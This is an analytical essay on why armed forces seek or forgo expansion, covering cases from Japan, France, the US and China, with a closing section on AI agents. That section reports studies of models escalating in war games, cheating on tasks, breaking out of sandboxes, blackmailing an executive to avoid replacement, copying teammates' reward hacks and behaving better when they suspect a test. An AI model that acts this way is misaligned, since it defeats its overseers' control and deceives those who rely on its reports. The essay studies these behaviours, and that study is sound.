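Most armies never overthrow their governments, and those that do may be unusual. Suppose that one army in ten has leaders who strongly want money and power, and that 20 percent of these armies seize power in a given decade, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 armies, the first group would stage 20 coups and the second group nine. A researcher who looked only at the 29 military governments would find such leaders in 69 percent of them, although only 10 percent of all armies have them.

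Leon finds that coups are more likely when military spending is low, which suggests another kind of selection. Officers who take power may be no greedier than others but have more to complain about, and a rise in spending after the coup may only bring their forces up to a normal level. Coup leaders also do not always speak for their armies. Collier and Hoeffler point out that captains, majors and colonels have all launched coups. Liberia's new ruler in 1980 was a sergeant, who may have shared few goals with the generals he displaced.

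The ruler's background may matter as well. Kim cites a study by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam of more than 2,500 national leaders from 1875 to 2004, which found that those who had served in the military but never seen combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. If combat experience makes such a difference, "officers" is too broad a category for predicting whether a military government will go to war.

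Selection bias is a smaller problem in Japan and Germany, because their officers inherited their freedom from civilian control. The Japanese generals of 1912 had not been chosen for their willingness to overthrow a government, but they brought one down when it refused to fund two new divisions. However, Japan had modeled its general staff on Prussia's, so the two armies are not independent examples. They may have behaved alike because any army in their position would, or because Japan's army had learned from Prussia's what an army was entitled to.

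An army without civilian control can also influence which of its officers reach the top. In January 1937 the emperor asked Ugaki, by then retired, to form a government. The army refused to provide a war minister, partly because many officers had not forgiven him for abolishing four divisions in 1925, and he had to give up. The Japanese army had a general who was prepared to shrink it, but his colleagues could keep him out of office. Marshall and Powell, who were also willing to accept smaller forces, owed their posts to presidents.

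## Culture, incentives or a common drive: comparing the cases

The table compares eight cases of non-expansion by what the officers asked for, who decided, what the force received, and what happened if restraint loosened.

| Case | What officers asked for | Who decided | What the force received | When restraint loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, 1945–50 | Planners: 1.5 million or more; Marshall: far fewer | President and Congress | A promise of air support; its schools survived | In 1948 it began a 25-division programme written earlier |
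| Japan's forces, since 1954 | To keep their posts; slightly more money | Cabinet and Finance Ministry | Missile defence, missions abroad | The ministry's request jumped, but so did the threat |
| US services, 1989–93 | Smaller cuts than Powell's | Powell and Cheney, later Aspin | At first, a budget cut much smaller than the force cut | It did not loosen |
| China's PLA, since 1985 | Troops: unknown; businesses: compensation | Party leaders | A much larger budget | Permission to trade led to about 20,000 companies |
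| US drug patrols, 1986–99 | To stay out, later to keep the money | Congress and the Pentagon | A limited mission with some funding | Funding rose until 1992; the services then cut patrols |
| Swedish bomb, 1945–68 | The bomb in the 1950s, aircraft in the 1960s | Government and parliament | The Viggen aircraft | It did not loosen |
| Argentina, after 1983 | An end to trials, then better pay | Elected presidents | Legal protection and pardons | The army stayed out of the crisis of 2001 |
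| Pakistan, after the 1999 coup | Unknown | The head of the army | A smaller share of output than its statistical twin | The coup removed civilian control, but the share did not rise above the twin's |

In the most common type of case, people in the military wanted more than they could get. American planners wanted an army several times larger than the one Marshall would defend in public, General Swedlund wanted a bomb that parliament would not authorize, and Argentine mutineers wanted money they did not get. Japan probably belongs in this group, though few of its officers' own words are on record.

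The American services eventually supported the Base Force, accepting a cut to head off deeper ones. Whatever the PLA's leaders felt about corruption, they gave up its businesses as part of a bargain, expecting payment and complaining when it was small. General Ugaki made a similar trade in 1925 when he gave up four Japanese divisions and bought aircraft and tanks. The Pentagon's objections to the drug war and the Swedish services' loss of interest in nuclear weapons both protected work that officers valued more.

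That leaves few forces that may not have wanted to grow. Pakistan's army is one, although American payments after September 2001 gave it another source of money. Powell privately favoured deeper cuts than he proposed, but he was one officer and the service chiefs resisted him. The best candidates are the British and French chiefs of the 1930s, and the evidence about them comes from a scholar who denies that armies have wants in common.

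### One-year conscripts and the French army

Kier (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, argues that an army's culture determines what its officers believe its interests are. She was answering Posen and another political scientist, Jack Snyder, who held that armies prefer offensive doctrines because these justify bigger budgets, bring prestige and keep civilians out of military planning. Her main evidence is the French army between the world wars, which had most of these reasons to plan for attack but chose a defensive doctrine.

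French politicians had argued since the nineteenth century about what kind of army was safe to have at home. The Right wanted soldiers who served for years, because it expected only such men to put down an uprising. One of its speakers told parliament that a man with one year's service had learned to use his weapons but not to obey. The Left feared that obedience and wanted conscripts to go home before they acquired it. A coalition of centre and left-wing parties won control of parliament in 1924, and in 1928 it cut conscription to one year. Kier argues that the coalition did so because it saw the army as a danger to the republic, and that Germany had little influence on the decision.

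The army opposed the change to one-year conscription and lost. It then had to decide what one-year conscripts could do, and its senior officers were convinced that such soldiers could only defend. Marshal Philippe Pétain wrote that "the professional army is above all an offensive instrument". General Maxime Weygand thought short-service soldiers incapable of handling modern equipment. French war plans had called for an early thrust into Germany to cut the country in two, but in 1929 they became defensive.

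The law did not require a defensive doctrine. The German army had used reservists successfully in its opening attacks of 1914, and Napoleon had conquered much of Europe with a mass army. The French army of the 1930s had enough money for tanks and some officers who understood armoured warfare, and civilians left doctrine to the soldiers. In Kier's explanation, civilians set a limit for domestic reasons, and the army's beliefs turned that limit into a doctrine. An army with other beliefs might have responded to the same law by planning to attack.

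The officers' low opinion of conscripts was almost certainly sincere, rather than a pretext for winning back the longer service they wanted. Kier's best evidence comes from before the First World War, when French intelligence reported that the Germans would put reserve troops in the front line. The high command did not believe such troops could attack, so it dismissed the reports and underestimated the German offensive by twenty corps, or at least 680,000 men. It had nothing to gain by deceiving itself about the size of an invasion.

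Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, also doubted that conscripts could carry out an armoured offensive. In the 1930s he campaigned for seven armoured divisions that could strike into Germany, and he insisted that they be manned by 100,000 soldiers serving six years each. He knew that parliament would never accept a professional force. If he had been exaggerating the weaknesses of conscripts, he could have dropped this demand and still asked for the tanks. The high command rejected the plan partly because it would have taken the professionals out of the conscript army, and nobody seems to have proposed giving the armoured divisions to conscripts.

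To show that beliefs like these do not simply follow from a country's position, Kier also points to the peace talks of 1919, where France and Britain both wanted a weak Germany. The French proposed limiting Germany to an army of conscripts, because they had a low opinion of conscripts. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, feared that conscription would give Germany two million trained men in ten years, and insisted on a small professional force.

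### Objections to Kier

The usual explanation of French doctrine is the memory of the First World War. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the army's decision to shelter behind the Maginot Line to Pétain's reading of that war, and quotes the historian Robert Doughty's view that French planning could have gone very differently under Marshal Ferdinand Foch. Kier objects that the army spent most of the 1920s arguing about the war's lessons. Foch and several other generals wanted fortifications to serve as bases for attack, and by one estimate two-thirds of the articles in French military journals in the early 1920s favoured mechanized warfare. This shows that the war did not settle the matter at once, but it leaves open why Pétain's side won. The conscription law may have decided an argument that Pétain was already winning through his prestige.

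Posen explains the same doctrine by the balance of power: France was weaker than Germany, so it needed British help and avoided looking aggressive to get it. Kier found no evidence that French leaders worried about looking aggressive, and they were willing to offend Britain over other things, such as the occupation of Germany's Ruhr district. The timing also supports her explanation, since the plans changed four years before Hitler took power, and the army's own papers linked the change to conscription.

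In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, the historian Douglas Porch (2000) disputes Kier's claim that the doctrines of France and Britain led to their defeat. He blames both countries' failure to carry them out effectively. If he is right, Kier has less to explain, because officers might have chosen a workable doctrine on its merits. Her evidence about the doctrine's origins mostly stands, however, since a prejudice about conscripts can still lead to a sound doctrine.

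Porch's later book, *France in the Age of Total War* (2022), raises a different difficulty. It cites the German historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller's conclusion that French soldiers and politicians had no fundamental disagreement about security policy between the wars. Both accepted fortified borders, foreign alliances and universal conscription. This seems to conflict with the view that the Left had forced an alien system on the army. But officers could accept conscription in principle and still think one year of service was far too short, as they said at the time.

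The argument is less certain to hold outside France. In *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, Miller (2005) finds that it does not fit the United States, where Left and Right never fought over the army as they did in France. He attributes most changes in American army doctrine until about the middle of the Cold War to foreign threats. Later, he finds, the army used doctrine to protect itself from shifts in civilian policy, which is the search for autonomy that Posen's theory predicts. In *Culture Clash*, a critical review of cultural theories, Desch allows that they may usefully supplement other explanations, and Miller's history leaves them roughly that role.

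### Modest requests in the 1930s

Most of Kier's evidence is about how armies planned to fight, and an army can prefer defence while wanting as many soldiers as it can get. A defensive doctrine can also be expensive, as the Maginot Line was. Her French case does contain one hint about size. The army accepted the defensive doctrine partly because the arrangement let it keep the small and fairly independent professional core it valued most. Van Evera would call that core the army's essence.

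She also devotes about a page to budgets, which are much more directly relevant to the question. In 1936 General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the French army, asked for 9 billion francs. The left-wing Popular Front government thought this was too little and added 5 billion. During British rearmament planning in the mid-1930s, the Royal Air Force asked for so little that the Foreign Office complained, and ministers adopted larger programmes than the services had called necessary. One participant found it "curious how, all throughout, the Chiefs of Staff have been the moderating influence".

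These episodes come close to the hard case for a theory of expansion. Ministers were urging the chiefs to ask for more, so a larger request would probably have succeeded at little risk. Under the asking model, chiefs who still hold back cannot value growth very highly. The chiefs also had an honest reason to ask, besides the selfish one, because the danger from Germany was rising.

The chiefs' restraint has other possible explanations. French arms factories were outdated, and Porch reports that they could not meet the government's production targets, so Gamelin may have asked for what industry could deliver. British officers had lived through more than a decade of tight budgets and may have kept asking for what those budgets had allowed. The British army also had less chance of expanding than Kier implies, because Neville Chamberlain, as Chancellor of the Exchequer and then prime minister,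 fiercely opposed a large expansion. Posen, looking at the same British services, saw each of them arguing for the doctrine that would bring it the most money. A service can do that and still ask for a modest total, but Kier and Posen portray the same officers very differently.

If culture explains military behavior in general, officers who share a culture should want much the same things even when their personal stakes differ, and armies with different cultures should respond differently to the same offer or threat. The American services in 1990 fit the second prediction poorly, because most of them opposed large cuts to their own forces despite their famously different traditions. The first prediction has trouble with the PLA, whose combat units supported the order to leave business while its logistics officers, who ran much of the business, resisted. Logistics officers may have a culture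 of their own, but if the only evidence for it is that they defended their businesses, it explains nothing that their stake in those businesses does not already explain.

### Obedience, detection and punishment

An explanation based on incentives predicts the PLA's split. Pay and promotion can make officers want the military to grow, as Niskanen and Van Evera argued, and the threat of punishment can stop them from pursuing that growth. The American political scientist Peter Feaver gave the standard account of how the threat of punishment restrains officers in *Armed Servants* (2003).

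Feaver treats the government as an employer who cannot see everything an expert employee does. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the armed forces. Officers then choose whether to "work", which means doing what the civilians would want if they knew all the facts, or to "shirk", which means following their own preferences. Shirking includes leaking plans, delaying orders and exaggerating what an operation would cost. It has little to do with laziness and rarely amounts to mutiny.

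In a simplified version of the model, let b be what officers gain by getting their own way, p the chance that civilians detect and punish them, and F the penalty. Officers shirk when

b > p × F.

Suppose the penalty for evading an order is 10 and p is the probability of receiving it. Officers who would gain 6 by evading the order shirk if p is 0.5, because the expected penalty is only 5, but obey if p is 0.7. If they wanted something closer to what the government wants and would gain only 3, they would obey even if p were 0.4. Obedience alone therefore does not show whether officers fear punishment or largely agree with the government, and silence in the asking model is ambiguous in the same way.

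Argentina after 1983 fits the model well. Officers facing prison had much to gain by resisting, and the concessions after the first mutiny must have lowered the penalty that others expected. The mutinies stopped only after loyal troops crushed the fourth and a court sentenced its leader to life in prison. President Menem's pardons had also removed much of the original grievance, so the gap and the penalty changed at about the same time.

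Feaver's account fits the drug war less well. If the Joint Chiefs inflated their estimate of the ships and battalions needed to close the borders, as Congressman Hunter alleged, they were shirking in Feaver's sense. But the Secretary of Defense opposed the mission as firmly as they did. When two civilian masters disagree, officers can obey one by resisting the other, and the fear of punishment does not explain which they choose.

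If incentives explain how officers behave, officers with the same powers, stakes and risks should not behave very differently. Admiral Crowe and General Powell held the same office under the same law within a year or so of each other, yet Crowe shelved the cuts that Powell drove through. Incentives may still explain the difference, because the world changed a good deal in that year. It is harder to explain by incentives why General von Heeringen refused Ludendorff's three extra corps to keep the army aristocratic. Consistent with Kier's argument, one can call aristocratic exclusiveness an incentive only after understanding what the Prussian army believed about itself.

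Feaver's model also assumes a gap between what officers and civilians want. It explains why officers who want their forces to grow would hide or abandon that wish, but not where the wish comes from. The model is therefore compatible with a common drive, and even requires something like one wherever civilians have to watch their armed forces closely to keep them small.

### The version of a common drive that survives

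The cases are consistent with a tendency to expand that can be restrained: in most armed forces, senior officers try to get more for their own service than its task requires, and resist losing what it has, but laws, budgets and the fear of dismissal often stop them. The first row of the table rules out a drive that always produces growth.

The cases show militaries defending what they have more clearly than they show them seeking to grow. Japanese officers fought the cuts of 2004, the American services fought Powell's cuts, and the Pentagon fought for counter-drug funding it had not originally wanted. Clear attempts to grow beyond any evident need are rarer. They include the airmen's proposal for 105 air groups and the War Department's decision to suddenly double the size of its proposed army when the Navy named a high figure.

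The claim that militaries seek "more" can be tested only if "more" is defined. If it can mean soldiers, money, prestige, autonomy or the preservation of old habits, almost any behaviour will confirm it. A drive for size alone is testable, but it fits the cases badly. The American army helped its airmen to leave, von Heeringen refused additional corps, and the French army prized a small professional core. A drive for money fits better. It is consistent with the PLA, which shrank and grew rich, but Gamelin, the British chiefs and Pakistan count against it. A drive for autonomy fits the Argentine mutineers and the French generals. The strongest evidence against it is the PLA, whose leaders seem to have given up most of its independent income with little objection in principle.

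Even a drive found in every army might not be convergent, because it could come from the career interests that Van Evera describes. Comparing armies that treat careers differently would help settle this. China's army accepted very large cuts, and its demobilized officers kept their salaries, but its officers also lived under a party that imprisons people who resist it.

### When a hidden drive cannot be refuted

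Restraint sometimes hides an army's wish to expand, as it did when Marshall sent back his planners' larger figures. This explanation becomes a problem when proponents of a common drive apply it to every army that did not expand, including those no longer restrained.

Suppose an observer thinks a force is equally likely to want growth or to be content with its size. Under tight restraint, nine in ten forces that want growth would stay quiet, as would every contented one, so staying quiet lowers the probability that a force wants growth only from 50 to 47 percent. Under loose restraint, if only two in ten of the forces that want growth would stay quiet, it lowers that probability from 50 to 17 percent. Someone who believes in a common drive to expand, and who infers another hidden restraint whenever an army stays quiet, is assuming that nine or all ten in ten would stay quiet even when restraint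 looks loose. On that assumption, an army's staying quiet is little or no evidence against the drive.

Researchers can avoid this problem by stating their prediction before looking at what the army did. They should name the restraint, say when it loosened, and specify what they expect the officers to seek afterward and within how many years. They should support the claim of restraint with evidence such as a law, a budget ceiling or the dismissal of an officer who spoke up, and not infer it from the army's silence. If there are no private papers and no loosening of restraint, as with the PLA's views on its troop cuts, they should record the army's wishes as "unknown" rather than assume either a hidden wish to expand or contentment.

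Cultural explanations need the same discipline, because one can always attribute to an army whatever beliefs would have produced its behaviour. Kier's use of the 1914 intelligence reports is a good model, because she found that the belief had shaped an earlier decision and harmed the people who held it. Equivalent evidence for a drive would be officers pursuing growth even when it hurt their own task. The Air Staff would have done this in 1940 if it had tried to keep every production line open instead of closing the fighter lines.

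Few of the cases are strong evidence by these standards. The American army's 25-division programme is, because the army's staff wrote it before the money came. Japan's jump in requests is weaker evidence, because the threat from China was growing at the same time. In Pakistan, the coup removed civilian control while the rivalry with India continued, so the case is evidence against a drive for a larger share of national output, unless American money explains the outcome.

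### Counting every case

All eight cases in the table were chosen because a force did not expand. The table can therefore show that non-expansion happens and how, but not how often. Nor can it show whether armies usually stay small because their wish to expand was blocked, or whether contented armies are rare. Armies that quarrel with their governments leave memoirs and hearings, while historians may have little reason to write about a contented army whose budget nobody disputed.

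The study of American government agencies had a similar problem. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman examined 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended, which helped establish the idea that agencies are practically immortal. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that Kaufman's method missed every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, so the sample favoured survivors.

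Lewis instead counted the agencies created from 1946 to 1997 using the federal government's manual, which lists abolished agencies as well as existing ones. Of those 426 agencies, the government had terminated 251 by the end of the period. That is 59 percent (his article prints 62), compared with Kaufman's 6 percent. The two men studied different periods, and agencies founded before the war may have been more durable, but a good part of the difference comes from Lewis including abolished agencies.

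He then asked what affected an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It more than tripled if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when it created the agency and the other party later controlled both. War more than doubled the rate, because presidents reorganize the government to fight. Agencies created by Congress were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order.

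These figures are strong evidence about restraint but almost none about what officials wanted, since an agency whose opponents win an election can disappear however hard its staff fight for it. Lewis also had to decide what counts as a termination. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board took over its remaining functions. He counts this as a termination because the organization had lost its identity. It is similarly hard to decide whether an army has shrunk when its soldiers move to another force, as when Chinese soldiers left the PLA for the armed police.

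A fair sample of armed forces would begin with a list that ignores what became of them, such as every national army, navy and air force that existed in 1950 or was created later. It would include forces that governments have since disbanded, like those of Panama and Haiti. Researchers would then look for moments when money or permission became easier to get for reasons unconnected with the force or its enemies. A jump in world oil prices, for instance, can double an exporting country's revenue in a year without making its neighbours more dangerous. Researchers could then check whether only the generals ask for much more, which would mean the drive is specific to armed forces, or whether the education ministry does too, which would mean government departments share it.

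One group of researchers should date and grade the restraints without knowing what the officers requested, so that nobody can look for hidden restraints after seeing the requests. Records of the requests will often be missing, and dropping the forces that lack them would repeat Kaufman's mistake in another form. The governments that open their military archives are mostly democracies with firm civilian control, so the armies left in the sample would be those most used to asking for less than they want.

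## What AI agents do when offered resources or command

Researchers can put the same AI system through the same situation many times and change one thing, whereas historians cannot rerun the American budget talks of 1946 with a more generous President. Most of these AI experiments use agents, which are language models (the systems behind chatbots) set up to take actions over many steps.

### Simulated nations in 2024

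In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. In each game, the same model played all eight. Each country had a short history and goals loosely based on those of a real country. Some wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. In each of 14 turns, the agents chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks and disarmament to a full nuclear attack.

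The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one starting with no conflict, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. All five built up their countries' military capacity in every scenario, although they could have disarmed and the game's rules rewarded disarmament with political stability and influence abroad.

Models differed much more in how violent they became. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.2 percent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which once justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it," did so in 7 percent. It is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

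The arms build-up may not reflect a drive to expand. Each agent was playing a head of state rather than a chief of staff. It had seven neighbours, some with goals that conflicted with its own, and the same model was arming all of them. Balance-of-power theory would predict a build-up in that position whatever the agent wanted for itself. A better test would surround one agent with countries that disarm and see whether it keeps arming.

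Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equated military spending with security. They also suggest that the models may have picked up a bias from the scholarly literature, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they wind down. They did not test that idea, and they acknowledge that different instructions could have made the agents more or less aggressive.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

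In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear powers. Every turn, it announced what it intended to do, then chose its actual move from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more violent one.

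Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, starting with a minimal concession. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Human officers in a losing argument have often settled for less, as the American Army's chief of staff did over the Base Force. But Payne's scenarios gave the models reasons to hold out. In some, a leader who backed down risked losing allies, and in others the regime's survival was at stake. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, or that training had somehow made capitulation harder to learn than escalation.

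GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them and won 75 percent of its contests. In games without a deadline, it used those weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every contest against the other two models. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, an observer who saw only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, much as an observer of Japan's budget requests before 2022 might have called its Defense Ministry modest.

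Neither study included human players. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did. In its simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The developers of Payne's three models have since released much more capable ones, which may play differently.

### Keeping to limits

War games put a model in command and tell it to pursue a country's interests, so they reveal little about whether it would keep to limits set by its own superiors, as Japan's forces did for decades. Tests of cheating address that question more directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way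 that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

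| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If cheating came from something that all goal-directed agents share, the rates would probably be closer together. Companies build these language models in broadly similar ways, yet the rates differ by a factor of nearly eight among Google's models alone. The most likely explanation is that details of training determine how often an agent cheats, which would make the behaviour contingent. However, the models also differ in size and ability, and Gray Swan's test did not separate the effects of these differences from those of training.

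Anthropic's tests of successive models also suggest that, at least over the range tested, a model with more skill at finding security flaws does not break out of its test environment more often. The company gave its models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports rates of 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, the newest model. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known security flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

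The agents' reasons for breaking rules also matter. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model got around a safeguard or a faulty permission check in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. According to the company, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. An officer who takes another regiment's trucks to arrive on time behaves in roughly the same way. This is bad discipline but not an organizational drive, because the officer wants the trucks only for the march.

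The instrumental convergence thesis is harder to set aside because it is about means, and some of these agents did take whatever access helped with their task. But nobody reported that the agents kept the access for later tasks or gathered more than the current task required. In Thorstad's terms, the incidents are some evidence for Goal Pursuit and none for the catastrophic version.

### Orders and bad examples

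A government can give its army a direct order and threaten to punish disobedience. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested a similar approach on 22 AI models across 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated 33.0 percent of the time when the instructions didn't mention cheating, and 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more often after a warning than without one.

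Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests. It counted as cheating any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes one model that raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway, and another that recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. These agents were shirking in Feaver's sense, even though they knew what their employer wanted. Failing the test may be a weak penalty, though, because an agent that could not have passed honestly loses nothing by being caught.

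All these tests examined agents one at a time or in small groups. An AI-run force, in which AI systems do most of the planning, command or fighting that officers and soldiers do now, would contain many agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents behave in that situation, running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

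The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a different problem that came with no examples, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

This resembles how organizational culture forms, when newcomers learn how work is done from what their colleagues get away with. It weakens the case for judging an AI-run force by the score of a single agent. A model that cheats in 1 percent of runs alone may cheat much more often among thousands of copies if one early cheat gets into the shared record. The same experiments give some support to cultural explanations, because identical models behaved very differently depending on what they had seen others do. But Vaid measured cheating, and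 a desire for larger budgets may not spread in the same way.

### Asking for more and accepting replacement

Niskanen's officials ask for money without breaking any rules, but researchers have measured rule-breaking by AI agents far more than they have measured what agents ask for. A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Suppose a task needs 100 hours of computing time, and the agent will receive whatever amount it requests. Requesting 120 hours would be ordinary caution, but requesting 1,000 would not, and the experimenter could look for the reason by changing what happens to the unused hours. An agent that requests 1,000 hours only when it can carry the unused ones over to later tasks is treating computing time as a general-purpose resource, as an agent with a convergent drive would. If it requests 1,000 even when unused hours expire, it is probably just bad at estimating.

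The experimenter could also penalize large requests or make them likely to fail. With human officers, researchers usually have to guess the chance of success and the penalty for asking. In the experiment they would know both, so they could learn much more from an agent that didn't ask than from Argentine or Japanese officers who didn't.

There is more evidence on whether models accept being replaced. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it with another system and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs in the main version of the test. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model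 to protect itself, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

The result resembles the human cases, in which armed forces mostly defended what they had, and Gallow includes preserving present goals in his list of convergent pursuits. If AI agents have a common drive, it may be more likely to appear as resistance to replacement than as requests for growth. But the models in this experiment were also more than a year older than those in Gray Swan's table, and training has changed a lot since then.

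### Models that suspect a test

Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the email scenario was probably a test, and sometimes that it was real. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it thought it was being tested and in 55 percent of those in which it thought the situation was real. The model formed these beliefs itself, so they may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the gap is large, and it is worrying that the model blackmailed more often when it thought the situation was real.

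Awareness of being tested affects newer models' choices more often. In Anthropic's safety audits, an AI investigator examines a model's internal activity, and a second model then judges whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 percent of audits for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how much this awareness changes the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

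One can at least work out how much it could matter. Let r be the share of test runs in which a model breaks a limit and s the share in which it suspects a test. In the worst case, suspicion prevents every violation, so all of them come from the remaining runs, and the rate without suspicion is

r / (1 − s).

If r is 3.1 percent, as in the sandbox test of Mythos 5.2, and s is 43 percent, the rate without suspicion would be 5.4 percent, still far below the 39 percent of Mythos 5. But if the model suspected a test in 90 percent of runs, the same r would be consistent with a rate of 31 percent in the other runs. The 43 percent comes from a different set of tests, so we can't simply combine it with the sandbox result. The improvement between versions is probably real if the model suspected a test in only a moderate share of sandbox runs, but it could be mostly an illusion if the model did so in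 nearly all of them.

Armies pose the same problem, since their public requests can hide what they want. Reading a model's internal activity is the closest equivalent to reading the papers of Marshall's planners, though the methods are newer and much harder to check than a memorandum.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Outside the company, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment (harmful goals or habits of the model's own) is low in Anthropic's newest model, although he disputes another of the company's safety decisions.

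The possibility of a sudden change is harder to test because the rewards in these experiments are tiny. An agent that cheats gets credit for a programming task, while one that commanded an army could gain far more and might be more likely to succeed. In the asking model, both differences make a request more likely, and GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that a model's restraint can disappear quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating for small rewards is a bad sign for larger ones, which seems right. Honesty over small rewards is much weaker evidence of honesty over large ones, but anyone who put a well-behaved model in command would be relying on it.

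## Which restraints on human forces would hold an AI-run force

Civilians have rarely had to rely on an army's good behaviour alone to keep it small. In the historical cases, soldiers demanded to go home, recruits stayed away, parliaments refused money, and officers had seen colleagues suffer for speaking up. No country has an AI-run force yet, so nobody can observe which of these restraints would survive. But each depended on facts about human soldiers or the people who paid them, and we can ask whether those facts would hold for an AI-run force.

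### Soldiers, recruits and money

American soldiers protested in Manila in 1946 because they wanted to see their families. An AI-run force would have few people who felt that way, and it could probably stay in the field as long as somebody paid for fuel and electricity.

Soldiers' reluctance matters even more when a leader turns an army against its own country. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and that any of them may refuse. They regard the need for a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" as a significant safeguard against tyranny, and expect that replacing those people with obedient AI agents would seriously weaken it.

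A lack of recruits would not limit an AI-run force much. It could make up a shortfall like the US Army's in 1947 by starting more copies of a model, provided it had the computer chips. It would still need drones, ships and ammunition, which can't be copied the way a model can. Hardware would therefore limit the force instead of people, and a parliament can count hardware and refuse to buy it.

Control of money looks like the strongest of the old restraints, though a budget ceiling would limit an AI-run force less than it limits human forces now. If a force spends 50 of its budget of 100 on people and 50 on equipment, and AI systems can do the people's work for 5, it can buy 90 percent more equipment without a larger budget. A parliament that wanted to keep such a force small would have to cap weapons and computing power as well as spending.

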